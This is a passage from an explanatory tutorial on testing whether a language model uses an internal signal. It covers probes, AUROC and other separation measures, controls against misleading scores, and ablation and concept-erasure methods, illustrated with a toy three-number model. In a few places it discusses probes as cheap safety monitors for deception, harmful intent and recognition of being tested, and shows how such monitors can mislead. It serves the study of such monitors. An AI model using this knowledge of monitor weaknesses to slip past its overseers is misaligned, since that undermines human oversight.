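# How to test whether a model uses an internal signal, and not only whether the signal predicts the labels

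## Probes, hidden states and what it means for a model to use a signal

A neural network computes its output in stages, and anyone with access to the model can record the list of numbers it holds at each stage. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, search these numbers for quantities that track something of interest, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. A *signal* here is an internal quantity that someone uses to classify inputs. A signal can classify inputs almost perfectly and still have no influence on the network's output, so testing its influence requires a different kind of experiment from testing how well it classifies.

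### Hidden states, directions and features

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model turns each token into a vector and then transforms these vectors through a long chain of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's vector for the last token. A *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA-2-13B, a language model Meta released in 2023, each hidden state consists of 5,120 numbers.

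In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer L as

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Later layers read from it and add to it in turn. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and information can remain there long after the last computation that had any need of it.

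Individual entries of the residual stream seldom mean much, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. Researchers therefore look for a *direction*, a unit vector in the space of hidden states. Projecting a hidden state onto a direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products) gives one number. If the direction corresponds to a concept, this number should be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Researchers work on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings but not a general law.

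In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that represents whether a statement is true. They ran short, uncontroversial statements written from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", through models of the LLaMA-2 family. For LLaMA-2-13B, they recorded the hidden state at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. When they plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. They then subtracted the average state of the false statements from that of the true ones and took this mean difference as a candidate for the truth direction. To score a new statement for truth, they projected its hidden state onto this direction and passed the result through a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

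This is an example of a *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to run labelled inputs through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, train the classifier to predict the labels from those activations, and test it on unseen examples. The language model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are the fitted weights and offset, so w gives a direction and b sets the threshold. The mean difference is one way to obtain w, but logistic regression, which adjusts w step by step to reduce the classification error, is more common.

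A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds candidate signals without the labels that probes need. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions, one for each number. The SAE is trained to rebuild states accurately with few non-zero numbers. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, which has its own direction and an activation (how strongly it is present in this state). Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it.

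The two tools connect through a short piece of algebra, which Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use to take a truth probe apart. If h is approximately the sum of feature directions d_i weighted by their activations f_i, then

w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i).

The probe's reading is thus a sum of contributions from features, each of which depends on how active the feature is and how closely its direction lines up with the probe's. The model's output doesn't appear in this sum or in the training of either tool, since the probe is trained to fit the labels and the autoencoder to fit the hidden states. The two tools therefore don't show whether the model uses the quantity they find.

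### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a model answers by using its truth signal combines at least three claims. One might say this if a probe recovers truth from the model's hidden states and the model mostly marks statements correctly when a prompt asks it to label them TRUE or FALSE.

The label is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden state. The signal is *necessary* for the behaviour if the behaviour fails or weakens when the signal becomes unavailable. It is *sufficient* if setting it to another value is enough to change the behaviour accordingly, so that a false statement whose truth signal takes the value typical of true statements gets the answer TRUE. (Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only the component in question is active. The test they describe for it, which copies the component's value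 into a run that lacks the information, corresponds to the weaker reading.)

A probe can decode a label from a signal that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output, because the residual stream keeps information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from the vectors that represent the objects, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not affect the prediction. At the middle layers, the replacement changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count, so a signal can also influence the output without being easy to decode. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests language models on yes/no questions about which of two things causes the other. It compares a linear probe on the hidden state with the model's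 own answer in the same run, and reports that models can encode the direction of causation but fail to express it in their answers.

A signal can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it. For example, a model may answer TRUE only when the statement is true and the prompt asks for a verdict. Removing the truth signal would then spoil the answers, but strengthening it in a prompt that asks for something else would not produce a verdict. A component can also be necessary for reasons that are not specific to judging truth. If removing it stops the model from producing grammatical text, the model will fail at judging statements along with every other task.

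A model can use a signal even if removing that signal barely changes its answer, because other components may take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of backup components that are normally inactive and start to work when another component is removed. In such a network, giving the main signal a different value, instead of removing it, could still change the answer.

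### Why use requires ordinary inputs

Another difficulty with sufficiency is that an experimenter can set a hidden state to values the model never produces by itself, and some of these will change the output through connections that normally carry no signal. Makelov and colleagues call a direction *causally disconnected* if the value of the projection onto it never affects the output. They call it *dormant* if replacing the projection with its value from another ordinary input leaves the output nearly unchanged for almost every pair of inputs, but some other value changes the output substantially. Both conditions depend on the distribution of inputs, so a direction that is dormant on one kind of text could be active on another.

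A model *uses* a signal if its own computation on ordinary inputs depends on the signal to produce the output. This definition separates what the model does from what an intervention can make it do. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make the same distinction in *Whose Effect Is It?* when they ask whether an intervention's effect comes from the network or from the method that chose the intervention. Use is also a matter of degree. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) shifted a model's representation of a premise along a truth direction and measured where the conclusion then fell along that direction. They inferred that such directions are among the causal mediators of the model's inferences, but did not conclude that they are the only ones.

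Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes a similar proposal. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but by this standard it does not represent the ink, because its owner does nothing that relates to ink. The owner could also use the map to mop up spilled milk, an effect unrelated to the streets drawn on it. In a network, the first case corresponds to information that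 a probe can decode but the network does not use, and the second to an intervention that changes the output for reasons unrelated to the signal's supposed meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein also include use among their four requirements for a belief-like representation, arguing that a belief should guide what the system does.

### Where a correlation can come from

At least three causal arrangements produce a signal that correlates with a label.

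In one case, the text determines whether the statement is true, the network computes a signal that reflects this, and later layers use that signal to form the answer.

A signal can also predict the label because both depend on the input, without the signal affecting the model's answer. The probability of a text could be such a signal. In the statements about cities that Marks and Tegmark used, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. A probe trained only on those statements could score well by detecting probability. For the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63, so the same probe would tend to get them wrong.

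In the remaining case, the signal is a by-product of something else the network computes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, where a probe may appear to find grammatical categories in a hidden state but mainly detect which word is present, because most words belong to predictable categories. The model may rely heavily on the word's identity without using its category.

Better data can expose some of these cases. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took truth probes that had done well on a dataset without negations and tested them on negated sentences. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. But even if a signal tracked truth on every possible sentence, later layers might not use it, and recordings of undisturbed runs would look the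 same whether they did or not. To find out, one has to hold the input fixed, change only the signal, and see whether the output changes.

### A model with three numbers

Nobody knows in advance which signals a real language model uses, so it is hard to tell when a test has gone wrong. A model small enough to write down avoids this problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, where +1 can be read as "the statement is true". The hidden state has three numbers, h1, h2 and h3. The noise in h1 and h2 is normally distributed and independent.

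| Number | Value on ordinary inputs | Follows the label | Enters the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3y plus noise of standard deviation 1.5 | yes | no |
| h2 | y plus noise of standard deviation 1 | yes | yes |
| h3 | always 0 | no | yes |

The output is h2 + h3, and its sign is the model's answer. Since h3 is always 0, the answer is wrong only when the noise in h2 has the opposite sign to the label and a magnitude greater than 1. This happens in 16% of cases, so the model is right 84% of the time.

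The model is built so that h1 predicts the label but does not affect the output, like information left over in the residual stream. All of the model's accuracy comes from h2. The third number, h3, is always 0, so it carries no information about the label, but any other value would directly change the output. The design resembles a noiseless network by Makelov and colleagues, in which one number has no effect on the output, one stays at zero and one carries the input through. The model uses only h2, so a sound test of use should identify it.

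Researchers disagree about how to test whether a model uses a signal. Some measure how well the signal separates the labels, often by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Others remove the signal from the hidden state and check what the model does worse. They ablate a direction or erase all the information that a given kind of probe could use to recover the label. Still others change the signal and check whether the output changes accordingly. They replace the signal with its value from another input (patching) or add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state (steering).

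## Measuring how well a signal separates the labels

Researchers usually measure separation first. If a probe predicts the labels of unseen examples better than chance, the hidden states contain information about the label, whether or not the model uses it. The measurement also takes little compute. Each input goes through the model once, and the researcher can then test thousands of directions on the recorded hidden states, whereas an intervention needs new runs for every direction, layer and strength. Probes are also attractive as monitors because they need so little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites an earlier probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled language models fine-tuned as monitors while using up to a million times less compute.

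A low score can also save work. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers decided in advance to try ablating the direction only if its AUROC reached 0.70 on held-out questions and clearly exceeded the AUROC from shuffled labels. Neither model met the condition, so they ran no ablation. Such a rule can miss a signal that a model depends on but a linear probe reads poorly, as with the image models that count objects.

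### Counting correctly ranked pairs

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists who were rating scans for signs of disease. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative example. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

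AUROC = (1 / n₊n₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(sᵢ⁺, sⱼ⁻),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, sᵢ⁺ and sⱼ⁻ are their scores, and S is the 1, ½ or 0 for the pair.

Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two positives score higher than all three negatives, and the third scores higher than all but the 0.6. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

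The area under the curve in the name is the same number. To draw the curve, we lower a threshold from the top of the scale and call everything above it positive. The curve plots the share of positives caught (the true-positive rate) against the share of negatives wrongly caught (the false-positive rate). It rises by a third when the threshold passes a positive and moves right by a third when the threshold passes a negative. When the threshold passes the negative at 0.6, two of the three positives are already above it, so the strip under that step has an area of ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9. All three positives are above the threshold when it passes each of the other two negatives, so those strips add 3/9 each, for a total of 8/9. Each strip's area is the number of positives that outrank one negative, divided by the nine pairs, so the total area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs.

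This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil also give a formula for the standard error of the AUROC. For 109 brain scans rated by one reader, they calculated an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. For the six scores above, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.15, so an AUROC of 8/9 on so few examples is weak evidence of how well the signal would separate the labels on other examples.

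### Distances between the two classes

Other measures describe the same separation as a distance. Suppose the scores of both classes are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the gap between the means in units of that standard deviation:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ.

Now subtract the score of a random negative from that of a random positive. The difference is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2, and the pair is in the right order whenever the difference is above zero. Hence

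AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The Fisher ratio divides the squared gap between the means by the variance within the classes, which makes it d′² here. (Some definitions differ by a constant factor.) Its main use is in choosing a direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe the Fisher discriminant, the direction that maximises this ratio:

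w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. Multiplying by the inverse covariance turns the mean difference away from directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Hidden states often have more dimensions than the dataset has examples, in which case Σ_W has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix to it first. Whether the best direction for classifying is also a good one for steering is a separate question.

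The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two classes. It equals the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. For the six scores above, it is 2/3. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, it equals 2Φ(d′/2) − 1. The distance can reveal a difference that AUROC misses. Bradley (2013), in *ROC curve equivalence using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, describes a classifier whose scores have the same mean in both classes but a larger variance among the positives. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, although extreme scores in either direction come mostly from positives.

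In the three-number model, the class means of h1 are 6 apart with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those of h2 are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4 | 2 | undefined (no spread) |
| Fisher ratio | 16 | 4 | undefined (no spread) |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Used by the model | no | yes | no |

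Every measure ranks h1 first, although the model does not use it. Thresholding h1 at 0 would label 98% of statements correctly, while the model labels 84% correctly. A Fisher discriminant fitted to all three numbers still gives h1 more weight than h2 (0.8 versus 0.6), and its AUROC is 0.999.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it does not require a threshold, and Bajwa and Poesio chose it over accuracy for this reason. Their logistic-regression probes produce scores centred on zero, but their mean-difference probes do not, so using a single threshold for both would make the comparison unfair. A threshold set on the training data also might not suit new data.

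The AUROC is convenient because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves it unchanged. A probe that gives every positive a probability of 0.51 and every negative 0.49 has a perfect AUROC, but its probabilities are badly calibrated because they indicate near-total uncertainty even though the probe makes no mistakes. If every score on new data rises by the same large amount, the AUROC on that data doesn't change, even though an alarm with the old threshold now goes off for every input.

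AUROC also ignores how common positives are, because each pair it compares has one positive and one negative. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance, so its d′ is about 2.9. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms then catches about 90% of the positives. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, 95% of its alarms would be right. If one input in 1,000 is positive instead, 100,000 inputs contain 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. The monitor catches 90 of the positives but also flags 4,995 negatives, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. A stricter threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only 72% of the positives, and about 7% of its alarms would be right. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports both the AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives for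 its detectors of harmful requests. The second figure is closer to what an operator would want to know.

Two probes with the same AUROC can also suit different uses. Bradley constructs two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.78 but whose ROC curves cross. One does better when false alarms must be rare, and the other when nearly all positives must be caught. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would choose.

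### Why separation cannot identify the signal in use

The AUROC formula contains only scores and labels, so it leaves out the model's output, just as the training of a probe does.

Suppose we rewire the three-number model so that its output is h1 + h3 instead of h2 + h3. The model now uses h1 and ignores h2, and its accuracy rises from 84% to 98%. The AUROCs are still 0.998, 0.92 and 0.5, because neither the hidden states nor the labels have changed. The two models use different signals but have identical separation scores, and more data would not help tell them apart. The same holds for d′, the Fisher ratio and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

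We can bring the output in through the labels, as a study of the model's behaviour does, such as the one by Aamir and Bin Adil, by labelling each example by what the model did instead of what was true. If we label the inputs of the original three-number model by its answers, h2 scores exactly 1, because the answer is the sign of h2, and h1 falls to 0.84. This ranks the two numbers correctly, but 0.84 is still a high score for a number with no influence on the answer. h1 scores that high because both it and the answer follow the truth of the statement. An unused copy of h2 elsewhere in the hidden state would also score 1.

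Some evidence suggests that separation and performance vary independently in real models too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the AUROC of probes on 25 tasks with how accurately two language models solved those tasks. The correlations were between −0.21 and 0.31, and none was statistically significant, but a comparison of only 25 tasks could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

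### Controls for a misleading score

A high score may not show that the hidden states contain the intended information. The probe may have memorised the examples, or the researcher may have tried so many layers that one scored well by chance. There are several controls for these errors.

**Held-out groups.** Testing on new examples is not enough if they closely resemble the training examples. Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions because they challenged their models several times on each one, and the episodes for one question share most of their text. In a pilot with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a mean-difference direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the episodes used to compute it and 0.53 on held-out questions. Each hidden state had 1,536 numbers, about thirty times the number of episodes. With so many more dimensions than examples, some direction will separate the examples under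 almost any labelling.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. When a random split put one prompt of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because the probe had learned the label of the training prompt, which was always wrong for the test prompt. Keeping both prompts of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

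A probe tested on held-out groups from the same dataset can still score well by relying on something all the groups share. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The training pairs had the same answer text and differed only in the instructions given to the model. The best score was 0.992 on another dataset built this way, but 0.706 on one where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed. Testing on a new kind of data can therefore reveal that a probe has learned a peculiarity of its dataset, but only if the new data lacks that peculiarity.

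**Control tasks.** A flexible probe may learn the task by itself from any hidden state that identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used the same tag every time the word occurred. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

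| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good only if we ignore how well the MLP memorises. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it is easier to tell there which word is present.

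Later work questioned control tasks, which assume that a hidden state cannot contain random tags, so that any success must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains its labels by prompting the model. It scored 74% on the random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The assumption is doubtful because a random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states contain the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states, and reports that this does not require tuning the probe to make it selective. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probe accuracy in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought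 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts it by subtracting the AUROC of a control probe from that of the real one.

**Shuffled labels.** A more general approach is to shuffle the labels, rerun the entire procedure and repeat this many times. The resulting scores show how well the method does by chance. The shuffle has to preserve any structure that could raise the score for an uninteresting reason. For instance, a model gives in more often on some questions than on others, so a probe that only identifies the question would score higher on the real labels than on labels shuffled across the whole dataset. Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled labels only among episodes of the same question. Each question then keeps its share of positives, so a probe can beat the shuffled scores only by picking up differences between episodes of the same question.

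**Correction for the search.** Researchers often probe every layer or attention head and report the best score. The best of many noisy scores tends to be above chance even when none of the probes can predict the labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer reached up to 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding holds up, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

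*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed twenty models for signs that they recognise being tested. In one version of Llama 3.2, the best of 15 layers had an AUROC of 0.860, while the average across layers was 0.556. The paper interprets such gaps as evidence that the signal is confined to particular layers. The gaps could also result from picking the highest of many noisy scores, especially in models whose average is below chance (0.5). A version of Gemma 3, for example, had a best score of 0.755 and an average of 0.465.

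One suitable correction is to record the highest score over all layers for each shuffle and compare the highest real score with those. The Holm correction instead makes the significance threshold for each layer stricter according to how many layers were tested. Yen applied it to 21 layers, and one layer's p-value rose from an apparently significant 0.046 to 0.93.

**Random directions.** Yen's study also shows that a score can pass a shuffle test and still mean little. When a language model splits a biography into separate claims, it sometimes replaces a deliberately altered year with the true one from memory. Yen took a probe trained on other conflicts between text and memory and tested whether it could distinguish claims with a restored year from claims that copied the altered one. At the last layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, and the shuffle test gave the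 lowest possible p-value. But scores for random directions at the same layer ranged widely, with 95% falling between 0.09 and 0.91. After the Holm correction, the probe beat random directions only at that layer, and only under two of Yen's three methods of drawing them.

Shuffling tests only whether the scores are related to the labels at all. If the classes differ along many directions, an arbitrary direction will pick up part of the difference and pass. In the three-number model, which is an extreme case, almost four in five random directions have an AUROC above 0.9 or below 0.1, and the low ones only need their sign reversed. The problem does not always arise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored test prompts and ordinary conversations along random directions in six models and found AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer. The range of AUROCs across random directions therefore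 has to be measured for each dataset. The average alone is uninformative, since a direction and its reverse are equally likely and their AUROCs average to 0.5.

**Baselines without the trained model.** The label may be easy to read from the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only surface features of the text. If that classifier does as well, the hidden states add nothing to what those features already reveal. A related baseline probes a network of the same design with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still carry information about the input that a probe can use. If a probe does no better on the trained network, there is no evidence that training produced the signal. This baseline tests the network's training, so Hewitt and Liang recommend complementing it with selectivity,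 which tests the probe.

**Positive controls.** A positive control guards against missing a signal that is present, whereas the controls so far guard against false positives. Aamir and Bin Adil ran their procedure on a distinction that the hidden states must contain, whether the user had objected at all, and obtained an AUROC of 1.000 in both models. This rules out a broken pipeline as the reason for their low scores on capitulation. Yen did find such a fault, in which a probe on a Mistral model scored at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534, because the code had inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Detecting whether the user objected is easy, so success there does not show that the pipeline could also detect a faint signal. Whether it could depends on the number of examples.

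The signal h1 would pass these checks. It scores 0.998 on new examples and 0.5 on average with shuffled labels, and a threshold on a single number can memorise almost nothing. Each check changes the examples, the labels, the direction or the network that supplies the hidden states, and then recalculates the separation score. None of them changes h1 while the model is running to see whether the answer changes.

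### When several layers tie

Once separation scores approach their maximum, they are a poor guide to where a model does something. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, the AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that, in three of four model families, its projection-based detectors exceeded 0.92 from early layers onward and stayed near the maximum. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, they fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Flat profiles are expected because the residual stream can carry early information through to the last layer.

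If several layers tie on AUROC, a researcher who only needs a detector can use any of them. Sadeghi and Becker picked a layer in advance at about 44% of each model's depth, and its AUROC, averaged over the concepts they studied, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three models. But the highest-scoring layer need not be the one where the model computes or uses the signal. A perfect AUROC means only that every positive example in the sample scores above every negative one, so it cannot rank two layers that both achieve it. Measures without an upper limit, such as d′, could break the tie, but they would favour the layer where the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread, and that layer may not be the one that matters for the output either.

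*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy can mislead. Small networks learned to track how deeply brackets are nested in a sequence, and in every architecture the probes reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. Jiang trained one of these networks, a four-layer Mamba (an alternative to the transformer), several times from different random starting points. The software broke the ties differently between runs, choosing sometimes layer 2 and sometimes layer 3. Ablating the probe's direction removed 12 to 14% of the network's above-chance accuracy at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging the results would have made this difference between layers look like variation between the trained networks. Jiang's solution is to take the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of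 the maximum. This rule makes the choice reproducible but gives no reason to think that the model reads the signal at that layer.

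## Removing the signal and measuring the damage

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue a large amount of information in models' hidden states. Probe scores cannot show which of this information the models needed, but removal experiments test this directly. If a model's answers depend on a signal, removing only that signal must change some of those answers. If the signal was helping, the model must also get worse at its task.

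Separation scores could not tell the two wirings of the three-number model apart. Setting one number to 0 and measuring the model's accuracy can.

| Number set to 0 | Accuracy when the output is h2 + h3 | Accuracy when the output is h1 + h3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 98% |
| h1 | 84% | 50% |
| h2 | 50% | 98% |
| h3 | 84% | 98% |

Without the number it uses, the model outputs 0 for every statement and does no better than guessing. The test correctly identifies h2 as the signal used in the original wiring and h1 as the signal used in the other. The test is this easy only because each signal has its own entry in the hidden state. In a real model, most of the difficulty is in removing the signal.

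### Ablating a component or a direction

The oldest way to remove a signal is to switch off part of the network, such as an MLP or an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer). If the part's output is a, zero ablation replaces it with a' = 0, and mean ablation replaces it with a' = ā, the average of a over a set of ordinary inputs. The rest of the network runs as usual.

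The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters when later layers rely on a constant. Suppose h3 were always 10 and the output were h2 + h3 − 10. The model would behave as before, and h3 would still carry no information about the label. Zero ablation of h3 would make the output negative for almost every statement and reduce accuracy to 50%, whereas mean ablation would leave h3 at 10 and change nothing. Mean ablation is the better test of whether the model uses the information because it removes only what varies between inputs.

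A component usually does several jobs, so researchers who have a candidate direction remove only that. For a unit vector w, directional ablation computes

h' = h − (h · w) w.

The projection of h' onto w is 0 for every input, and everything at right angles to w stays the same. A probe that reads w therefore gives every example the same score, but another probe may still predict the label. In the three-number model, the best direction for classifying was the Fisher discriminant, w = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The average true statement has the state (3, 1, 0), whose projection onto w is 3, so ablation turns it into (0.6, −0.8, 0). The average false statement becomes (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Because the classes still differ, a new probe would label 80% of statements correctly. The model reads h2, whose average now has the wrong sign in both classes, so it gives the right answer only 20% of the time.

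### Erasing everything a linear probe could find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) continues until no linear probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Project the states onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that it maps to zero. With two classes, this is directional ablation of w. With more classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and the projection removes them all.
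3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Combine the removed directions into one projection matrix P and use h' = Ph.

In the three-number model, the second round removes the direction (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Nothing of h1 or h2 then remains, and the model performs at chance.

INLP hides a label only from linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to GloVe, a set of English word vectors, to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations. Beforehand, a linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

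Mean projection protects against linear classifiers as well as INLP does, but it removes far fewer directions. For two classes, it ablates only the direction between the class averages. In the three-number model, this direction is (0.95, 0.32, 0). Ablating it moves both class averages to the origin and lowers the model's accuracy to 50%. INLP had to remove two directions to lower accuracy that far. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested both methods on gender in word vectors and found that a single mean projection protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen words less.

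One projection is enough because *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average state, so it does no better on the real states than it would if we replaced each state with its class average. If the class averages are equal, the replaced states are all identical and the predictor can only make a constant guess.

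Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the mean squared distance, among all transformations that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall average state and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions in the whitened space that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of the state that correlates with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a label with two values, this part spans at most one direction in the whitened space.

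Traces of a label can remain even when both classes have the same average. Suppose every negative example scores 0, a third of the positives score 2 and the other positives score −1. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 1/3, so reversing the score's sign ranks two-thirds of positive-negative pairs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns of this gap between the theorem and AUROC. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they could use information that no linear probe can find. For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser to every layer in turn.

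Unlike removing one signal, erasing a label may not show which signal a model uses. Mean projection and LEACE reduce the accuracy of both wirings of the three-number model to chance, because each wiring uses one of the two numbers that carry the label. This shows that the model depends on information about truth, but not whether that information comes from h1 or h2.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical information BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, needs to predict a word. They took the final hidden state at each word, erased one property with INLP, and passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts the word.

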